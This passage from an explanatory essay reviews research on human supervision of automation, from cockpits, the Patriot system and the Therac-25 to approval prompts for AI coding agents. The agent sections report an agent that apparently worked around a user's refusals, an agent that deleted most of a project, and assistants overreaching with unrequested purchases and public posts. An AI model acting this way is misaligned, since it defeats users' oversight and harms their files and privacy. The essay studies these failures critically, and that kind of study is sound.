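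Some conflicts were in the clearance itself. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, give the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In other cases the clearance was sensible, but the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did worst when the automation was at fault, and were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

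Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why pilots find it so hard to catch automated actions they did not request. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the instruments for the changes they expect instead of scanning all of them. For example, some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions on a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. A pilot who wanted only a new runway sees that the runway has changed and has no reason to look further, though he has technically consented to the deletion as well.

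Distrusting the automation doesn't seem to protect pilots from this. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to worse detection. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well. Either way, warning pilots not to trust the automation wouldn't tell them where to look.

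These experiments show that trained pilots can miss conflicts even when the machine needs their consent to act. No group worked under management by exception, so the experiments can't show whether the pilots would have missed more conflicts with only a veto.

### One operator and several vehicles

Ruff and colleagues compared the two arrangements in two studies where one person supervised up to four uncrewed aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that consent had significant advantages over manual control but a less certain advantage over exception. Consent gave operators the best performance and the best understanding of the situation in the first study, but there was no difference in the second. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that both studies applied one level of automation to everything from steering to managing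 the mission, so it's hard to tell which part of the automation mattered.

Their own experiment kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the help with scheduling and weapons. Twelve students and military personnel each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. In three versions, the operator armed and fired the weapons. In the fourth, the aircraft armed and fired them automatically once preset conditions were met, unless the operator vetoed the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. This version gave the best results on several measures, but its users showed signs of automation bias.

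No version proposed a shot and waited for approval, so the experiment compares management by exception with more manual control, not with management by consent. Twelve participants are also too few to show much about how often a veto fails.

Under management by exception, where the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it, she doesn't have to approve each action, but she still has to notice when a vehicle needs her. The model in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Mulitple UAVs* (2014) estimates how many vehicles one person can control, accounting for the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator. Delays caused by her loss of awareness cut that number by 36% under management by exception, so an operator who could manage ten vehicles if she always knew what each was doing could manage about six.

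The operator also has to decide when to step in. Early on, she may have too little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for clear evidence may leave her too little time to act. Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma with controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They used a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would handle only the exceptions.

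Cummings and Guerlain studied a simpler form of help, a recommendation, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. The US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. Sixty-four engineering students chose which missile to send to a new target, using a printed table of the missiles and the time left to redirect each one. Each student did the task once with symbols ranking the candidate missiles and once without. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because they had received intelligence that the computer's formula could not include.

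The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but not significantly more accurately. Those who had a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those who had a correct one. Some of the extra mistakes may have happened because they had to consider the intelligence as well as the table, which made the problem harder. As a precaution, Cummings and Guerlain left recommendations out of the next prototype, which would find the missiles that could reach the target but leave the choice to the operator.

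### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, a person decides whether to fire at the threats it identifies, while in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

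The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The system had classed the Tornado as a missile because its criteria for recognising one were too broad.

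The crew had to launch the interceptor, so this was effectively management by consent. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, likewise report that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track. If the crew had done nothing, the Tornado would probably have landed safely. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

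Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a Patriot system mistook an F/A-18 for a ballistic missile on 2 April. The launchers were on standby, and an officer ordered the crew to bring them to "ready". But the system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to fire without a further decision. The crew's action seemed to be a preparation but was in effect the last approval, because it changed the default from holding fire to firing.

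Accounts of the Patriot often fail to distinguish these cases. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes a management-by-exception system whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. That may accurately describe automatic mode, but it doesn't fit the crew that shot down the Tornado. They had more than ten seconds and launched the missile themselves, so a longer veto period would not have helped them.

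Jovchevski and colleagues cite the shootdowns as an example of automation bias. They define automation bias as requiring accessible evidence that contradicts the machine, which makes the Tornado a doubtful example. The battery crew's query had gone unanswered, which seemed to confirm the threat. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which limited what the crew knew about other aircraft in the area. The crew could have waited, but they believed a missile was about to hit them.

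How the Army used the Patriot made waiting less likely. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 2002 guidance named automatic engagement as the default mode, partly because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics also said training consisted of rote drills instead of practice in judgement. The system's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. An operator who has learned to fire quickly whenever the screen shows a threat will behave much the same in either mode.

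In a first-hand account of the Patriot published by the think tank CNAS (2017), the writer says he is less optimistic about such systems than he used to be. He thinks the technology may be the easiest part to fix and the human side is often the hardest.

### Aegis and the Iranian airliner

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships from the same kinds of threat and has similar modes, including one that fires unless a person intervenes. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Navy's approach with the Army's. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty.

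In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had intelligence warnings of an attack. Following the ship's Aegis system would have saved the airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

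"Correctly" slightly overstates how well the machine did. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* notes that the display did not show the rate at which the target's altitude was changing. To tell whether the airliner was climbing, the crew had to compare readings taken at different times and subtract them by hand during a battle.

These accidents are poor evidence about which doctrine is safer. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote appeared three years after the shootdown, which may explain some of its scepticism. The manual also tells sailors to assume that an aircraft is hostile if it doesn't identify itself and time is short. So a crew can make every decision itself and still have a default, which here is to treat the aircraft as an enemy.

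Soldiers don't always go along with a targeting system. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system that helps select targets. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage, although many people fear that automation bias will affect such decisions. This is compatible with the Tornado case, because people choosing whether to attack a distant target can avoid killing bystanders by doing nothing, whereas the Patriot crew thought that doing nothing would get them killed.

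### One key to resume

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, stopped whenever it detected a fault and waited for the operator. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could stop in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset it completely. After a "treatment pause", she could resume with the same settings by pressing P, for "proceed". She could do this up to five times before the machine required a reset.

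At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a radiation therapy machine shut down five seconds into a treatment. The screen showed an "H-tilt" error, a treatment pause and no dose delivered. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine stopped again. She kept pressing P after each pause until the fifth, when the machine suspended treatment. A technician from the manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with around 200 in a normal single treatment.

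In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription was for electrons and quickly corrected the entry. The software could miss a correction made that fast, leaving parts of the machine set up for different treatments. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The screen showed that the patient had received 6 of the prescribed 202 units, so she pressed P to proceed. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had already received an enormous overdose. The beam hit him again as he tried to get up, and he died five months later.

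The operators were used to pressing P because the machine stopped so often. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. One operator involved in an accident testified that such stops were ordinary, and that her instructors had told her of so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. An operator who had pressed P after hundreds of harmless faults, and now saw a reading of too little radiation, could reasonably think that resuming treatment would help the patient. An AI agent that constantly interrupts its user for approval could create the same habit.

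The stop gave patients some protection, because the beam stayed off until someone acted. But the operator couldn't tell from a code number whether the fault was dangerous, and the dose reading made things worse by giving her a reason to continue.

Making it harder to resume would have reduced the harm in Hamilton and perhaps in the first Tyler accident. It would not have helped the next patient in Tyler, three weeks later, because the same fault gave him a fatal overdose the first time the operator turned on the beam. She went for help instead of pressing P. The manufacturer's eventual corrections included software repairs and a rule that faults in the dose system would always suspend treatment, so that the operator had to re-enter the settings.

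### When the computer marks nothing

An operator can also fail to act because a warning system gives no alert. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, drew on their studies of software that marks possible cancers on mammograms (breast X-rays). The person reading the images decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The designers meant the marks only to draw attention to places the reader might overlook, so readers were not supposed to treat an unmarked image as a clean result.

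The software reduced mistakes by some readers on some images but increased them for others. Alberdi and colleagues found that complacency couldn't explain the increase, and that it could occur even among readers who said they distrusted the software. They suggest three ways a reader could miss an unmarked cancer.

She might search less of the image even if she doesn't trust the software, because checking false marks leaves her less time for everything else. Making the software more sensitive usually adds false marks as well, so a change meant to catch more cancers could cause a hurried reader to miss some, perhaps even ones the software had marked correctly.

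A reader might also find a suspicious area on an image, decide to recall the patient, and then change her mind because the software hasn't marked it. The clinic's procedure forbade this, but an unsure reader can stay within the rules by waiting for the marks before she decides, and then requiring stronger evidence to recall a patient whose image is unmarked. Nobody could detect this from her records, because she never reversed a decision.

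It is sometimes right to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 similar suspicious areas, of which 100 are cancer, and recalls a patient if the chance of cancer is above 5%. If the software marks 85% of the cancers and 40% of the harmless areas, it leaves 15 cancers and 540 harmless areas unmarked. The chance of cancer in an unmarked area is 15/555, or 2.7%, so she is right to be reassured.

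Now suppose the cancers are faint, and the software marks only 40% of them. It leaves 60 cancers and 540 harmless areas unmarked, so the chance of cancer is still 10% and she should recall every patient. A reader who knows only the software's average performance can't tell these situations apart, because she doesn't know which cancers it tends to miss.

### Taking back control

If the automation stops doing part of a task, the operator has to notice and take over that part. Psychologists call difficulty in doing this the out-of-the-loop problem. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for several problems, including losing track of what the system is doing, relying on it too much and becoming less vigilant.

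Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments on the effects of automating more of a task. More automation reduced workload and improved routine performance, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed, according to the summary in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

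Griffiths and colleagues tested the same idea with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Half had software that found aircraft on course to pass too close to each other and moved one to a new altitude. The other half had software that only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to decide which pairs needed action. Both versions dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

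The students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software had missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the five-mile separation that the students had to maintain. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The students with less automation were faster, but they also tried to resolve more conflicts that didn't exist.

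Loss of awareness is only the most likely reason for the delay, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well the students understood the situation. The students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when they felt busier or more tired than usual, although boredom is a common explanation for the delay. They were more likely to catch one when they trusted the software more than usual. The study did not replicate the team's earlier finding that rising trust slowed people down.

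These students had no manager to fear and no recommendation to argue with, and the experimenters paid them a bonus for doing well. Nothing suggests that they saw the conflicts and were reluctant to step in. Losing track of the system is a different problem from knowing that something is wrong but expecting blame for stopping it. A simple way to tell the two apart is to pause a simulation and ask the operator what the system is doing and what will happen next. Removing the penalty for overrides won't help an operator who can't answer, and better displays probably won't help one who describes the problem accurately but still leaves the system running.

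The pilots of an Airbus that crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 were willing to intervene. According to Olson's review of cockpit automation, the copilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, so the autopilot was set to climb while the crew kept trying to land. They didn't understand why the aircraft was resisting their inputs, and the autopilot's design at the time didn't let them override it by pushing against the controls. The nose rose until it was almost vertical, the aircraft stalled, and 264 people died.

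## How do people supervise AI agents that ask for approval?

An AI coding agent is a program that carries out software tasks on its user's computer. If the user asks it to fix a bug, it decides which files to read, what to change and which tests to run. Many agents ask for permission before some of these steps. This is management by consent, but the user may have to consent hundreds of times in a session.

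### What the user sees

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works. The user types a request, and a language model responds with a tool call, which is an instruction to do one thing, such as open a file. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the instruction and returns the result. The model then chooses the next step. Some tool calls can only search, read or edit files. Others are shell commands, lines of text that can start any program on the computer. The agent runs with the user's privileges, so it can usually delete anything the user could.

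The harness may show an approval prompt before it carries out a tool call. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for both words. The user could approve the script and also choose not to be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files in place.

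The user had to read a dense line of code to work out that the script changed a single word. Short commands can be even harder to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file.

Refusing a request may also do less to stop an agent than the user expects. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but kept working. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, and this user felt that Codex had found a way around the refusals.

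### How one answer becomes a default

When an agent asks for approval, it waits by default until the user responds. Choosing "don't ask again" reverses that default for later commands of the same kind, which run unless the user notices and interrupts them in time. Users can also allow certain commands in a settings file or turn the prompts off altogether.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Five percent of active users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which runs any code it receives. Anthropic considers the two practically the same. So nearly everyone who wrote a rule had allowed almost anything, though some may only have wanted to stop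 the agent from asking before each test.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

A lasting permission can do harm long after the need for it has passed. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of another agent, Cursor, who turned off its deletion protection to let it remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

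### Approving 97% of requests

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts for single actions. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex. But the figure, like any count of overrides, doesn't separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones.

People approve the agent's action 97% of the time. This isn't strictly a default effect, because the action doesn't happen unless they press a key. Like the Therac-25 operators who pressed P to resume treatment when the machine paused, they have a job to finish, and a safe default gives little protection when it also halts the user's work.

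Users treat plans differently from single requests. An agent can describe everything it intends to do before it starts, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently don't approve everything they are shown. But they may reject a plan just because they want a different design, rather than because they see any danger in it. Plans are also rarer than single requests and written in ordinary language, and we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences affects how users respond.

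### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did not run it.

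Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all requests. If the testers refused ordinary commands about as often, then testers late in a session were barely distinguishing the dangerous command from any other.

Repeated prompts may have worn down the testers' attention, which would explain the decline. But the testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, and so less careful from the start. Placing the dangerous prompt at random would rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account how the position was chosen.

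Fatigue explains only a small part of the failures, even if it caused the whole decline. Around 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts in their own work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

That last possibility is the main reason to doubt that the 13.6% applies to ordinary users, because a developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read. The testers knew they were being watched, though, which usually makes people more careful. The figure for people doing their own work could well be higher, but it would have to be several times higher for approval prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

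### The change of default

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that, by default, the agent used to ask for approval before every file write and shell command. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would instead start in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews actions in place of the user. The change took effect on 14 August. Users who had pinned a different default kept it, and anyone can still switch back.

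On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team plans. It would email large organisations on its Enterprise plan before changing their default.

The company that designed the experiment wants to remove most approval prompts, so it has an interest in showing that people answer them badly. It also chose the dangerous command and decided which results to publish. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, also write that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts, but they were introducing a similar feature at Cursor. The finding is plausible because researchers have seen people get used to repeated security warnings in other software. The exact percentages deserve less confidence until someone without a similar product repeats the experiment.

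The new default will also make the question harder to study. The people who still answer every prompt will increasingly be those who chose to, or whose employers require it, and they are probably more careful than average. If approval rates fall after August 2026, that won't mean users in general have become more vigilant.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

A user can supervise an agent by reading its requests for approval, or by letting it work, watching what it does and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how the balance between the two changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

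More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still monitor the agent but supervise it differently, with better instincts about when to step in.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* uses the same figure to point out that even experienced users let more than 90% of the agent's steps proceed without intervening. That could be appropriate, since most turns are short (the median is about 45 seconds) and many probably need no correction.

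Another possible explanation is that the extra interruptions replace refusals. A user who approves each action can object by refusing a request, but a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions manually and 21% when they don't. If the share of sessions without manual approval rose from 20% to 40%, interruptions would rise from 5% to 9% of turns without anybody becoming more watchful. A gap as large as 1% to 21% seems unlikely, so this probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but it could explain much of it.

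Anthropic compared users at different levels of experience, but the heaviest users are an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or had a bad accident with it may have stopped using it well before 750 sessions. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may therefore be due to who kept using the agent rather than to experience.

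In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic's own AI model classified the interruptions, and the reasons it identified were mostly about getting work done. A user who often interrupts for these reasons can still miss a dangerous command.

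Interruption also has the disadvantage of coming after the agent has started to act. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Among cases where they could tell whether the user had noticed, the user noticed immediately in 83%. But among cases where they could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved a permanent loss. Interruption therefore works well when the user can revise what the agent did, such as a bad design decision, but badly when the agent has deleted a folder with no backup.

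### Letting users write the rules

If people approve too readily when they are busy, they might do better to decide in advance what to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and personal data. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and announce publicly that the user was travelling.

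One group approved or denied each action. In a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group began by setting four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules first |
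|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts that the user approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent on the rules.

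The rules failed mainly because participants put off deciding what to allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the assistant is about to act, and most people then said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, the user had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran because of an "allow" rule.

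It is less clear why this group approved so much more than people who saw every action. The strictest participants may have chosen "never" and stopped seeing those prompts, leaving more permissive participants to answer them. That can explain part of the 67% in the table's last row but not the 40% in the row above, which counts everything that a "never" rule blocked. Perhaps people who have set up rules assume that whatever still reaches them is mostly safe, but Yan's experiment doesn't test this.

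The comparison between groups calls for some caution because Yan assigned people to the three groups at random at first, but later recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules. Nobody's money or messages were at stake. Yan also counted an action as overreach if the participant hadn't requested it, but some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance.

The second group saw barely half as many prompts as the first, and most of them were for overreach, but its members blocked no more overreach than the first group did. This is limited evidence on whether fewer prompts make people more careful, because with 18 prompts in about 11 minutes, nobody had time to become as tired as a developer does in a long session. Still, reducing the number of prompts can only restore attention that the prompts had worn down.

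### Inattention, trust or uninformative prompts?

A user who approves a request may not have read it, may have good reason to trust the agent, or may have read the request without being able to tell what it would do. Each explanation has some support.

Trust is the explanation most favourable to users. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. The estimate again came from Anthropic's own model, and it covers many products besides Claude Code. But if dangerous requests are rare, reading every request may not be worth the time. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read. A user would then spend nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command caught. That time would be well spent if the command would have deleted a year of research, but not if it would have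 deleted a scratch file.

Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues said they made distinctions of this kind. In a survey that followed the interviews, 76.6% of the 107 respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment where the agent could do little damage. People who behave this way could approve a very high share of requests and still be sensible supervisors.

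However, these answers are self-reported. Three quarters of people said they examined risky requests more carefully, but only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a plainly dangerous one. The testers were a different group with less at stake, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people overestimate how closely they read requests.

Even in the survey, fewer than half of respondents (47.7%) said they read approval requests carefully. A third skimmed them, a third had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. People checked even less under time pressure. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it.

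Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. This interviewee approved shell commands because of a deadline, so a system that learned from those clicks that such commands were acceptable would have mistaken deadline pressure for a lasting preference. A "Don't ask again" option shown in the same prompt as "yes" has the same weakness, because people see it when they most want the interruptions to end.

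The evidence on uninformative prompts comes mainly from Zhong and colleagues. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, including reports of confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and flaws that had not yet caused harm. In 105 of them, the way the user supervised the agent contributed to the problem. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. Some reports fell into both groups.

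These counts can't show how dangerous it is to turn the prompts off. Accident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how common the practice is. Eighty reports out of 290 is 28%, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off, but the two figures cover different products and periods, so the similarity may be a coincidence. People also have little reason to publicly report that they read a prompt and prevented an accident.

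Better wording won't solve the whole problem, because users can understand a request and still agree to it too easily. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a command whose text made the danger clear. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Participants who were asked to approve each action were evidently reading the prompts, since 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it post publicly about their trip. About a third approved each of the other five actions, such as reading recent bank transactions.

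Which of these explanations matters most probably depends on the user and the moment. A developer late in a long session has likely stopped reading the requests. One approving an unfamiliar script may read it closely and still not understand it. Someone planning a trip may understand the request and think it sounds helpful. A longer warning would do little for the developer who has stopped reading, and neither would a pause before the button becomes active do much for the one who can't follow the script.

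### Do agents make their supervisors worse?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people supervise agents less well the more they use them. An agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time the user does less of the underlying work, loses the skill to judge it and relies on shortcuts even more. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train future agents on people's responses, in which case careless approvals could teach the agents that careless behaviour is acceptable.

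The first half of this argument has good support. Practitioners describe the same overload, and 42.1% of those in Salerno's survey sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The loss of skill is much less certain. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper contains no new data and draws largely on research about chatbots and other kinds of automation. The rise in interruptions among experienced users counts against a simple version of their claim, though a user can interrupt often and still judge danger poorly.

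Fatigue and loss of skill would also call for different responses, because a break can help a tired user but not one who no longer understands the code. Anthropic's experiment measured people within a single session, and its usage data show how often users interrupted, but not whether the interruptions were warranted. To test for loss of skill, researchers would need to plant dangerous requests in the same users' work over several months and check whether the users catch fewer of them over time, even when rested.

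## Why do people who see a problem fail to stop or report it?

Many of the testers who approved Anthropic's dangerous command had probably not read it. But an operator can also notice a problem, believe it is serious, and still neither stop the machine nor tell anyone. Omission bias and fear of blame discourage people from both overriding a system and reporting a problem. Reporting also depends on other people. The operator has to know whom to tell, expect that person to act, and think that nobody else has already reported the problem.

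Suppose the factory worker from the earlier example can't stop the machine herself and has to phone a manager. A failure causes a loss of 9 units, and the call uses up time and goodwill worth 0.9 units. If the manager always acts, the call is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 0.9/9 = 10%. If the manager acts on only one report in four, the call prevents a quarter as much harm on average, so the threshold rises to 40%. If the manager acts on one in ten, the threshold reaches 100%, and the call only breaks even when failure is certain.

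Believing that someone else has already called has the same effect. If the worker thinks there is an 80% chance that a colleague has called, her own call matters only one time in five, and her threshold for calling is a 50% chance of failure. Five workers who all think this and put the chance of failure at 40% will all stay silent.

### Evidence from experiments and from interviews

Experiments support the idea that people hold back because they expect others to act. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students couldn't see or hear how the others were reacting, so believing that others were there must have made the difference.

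In another experiment that year, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did so when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Those who didn't report it often said they had decided the smoke wasn't dangerous, so calm companions may change how a person interprets what she sees. Both experiments used people with no assigned duty, whereas a nurse or a ship's officer on watch usually knows that she is responsible for dealing with a problem.

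Experiments on whether nurses defer to rank have had conflicting results. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger claiming to be a doctor phone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one set out to give it, although the label stated the limit. When Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let the nurses consult colleagues, only two of 18 were prepared to give the overdose. Nurses may therefore defer to rank mainly when they are unsure and alone.

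Questionnaire experiments suggest that people are reluctant to abandon a nearly finished task. Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked people whether to spend the last of a research budget on an aircraft when a competitor already had a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 85% said yes, compared with 17% when the question mentioned no earlier spending. Later experiments by Conlon and Garland suggested that closeness to completion mattered more than the money already spent.

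The evidence on futility and fear of looking foolish comes mostly from interviews and surveys. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom had at some time felt unable to raise a concern with their bosses. They most often mentioned fear of being seen negatively, and about a quarter thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. Interviews can reveal reasons that an experimenter wouldn't have thought of, but they can't show how many of these people would have spoken up if their bosses had listened.

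Unclear authority is even harder to study. Much of the evidence comes from accident inquiries, which leave out the times when confusion about who was in charge did no harm.

### Calling for help on a hospital ward

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team, which brings intensive-care skills to patients who are getting worse on ordinary wards. Staff are supposed to call the team when a patient meets written criteria, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90, and a nurse doesn't have to diagnose the problem first.

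The MERIT trial, whose results Hillman and colleagues published in 2005, tested these teams in 23 Australian hospitals. Researchers randomly chose 12 hospitals to introduce a team, while the other 11 kept their existing cardiac arrest teams. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, a later analysis of the trial, describes two months of baseline measurement, four months of staff education and six months with the teams in operation. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths.

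| Rate per 1,000 admissions | Control hospitals | Hospitals with the new team |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Main outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Staff called for help almost three times as often in the hospitals with the new team, but none of the differences in outcomes was statistically significant. One possible reason is that staff still didn't call often enough. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients in those hospitals who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

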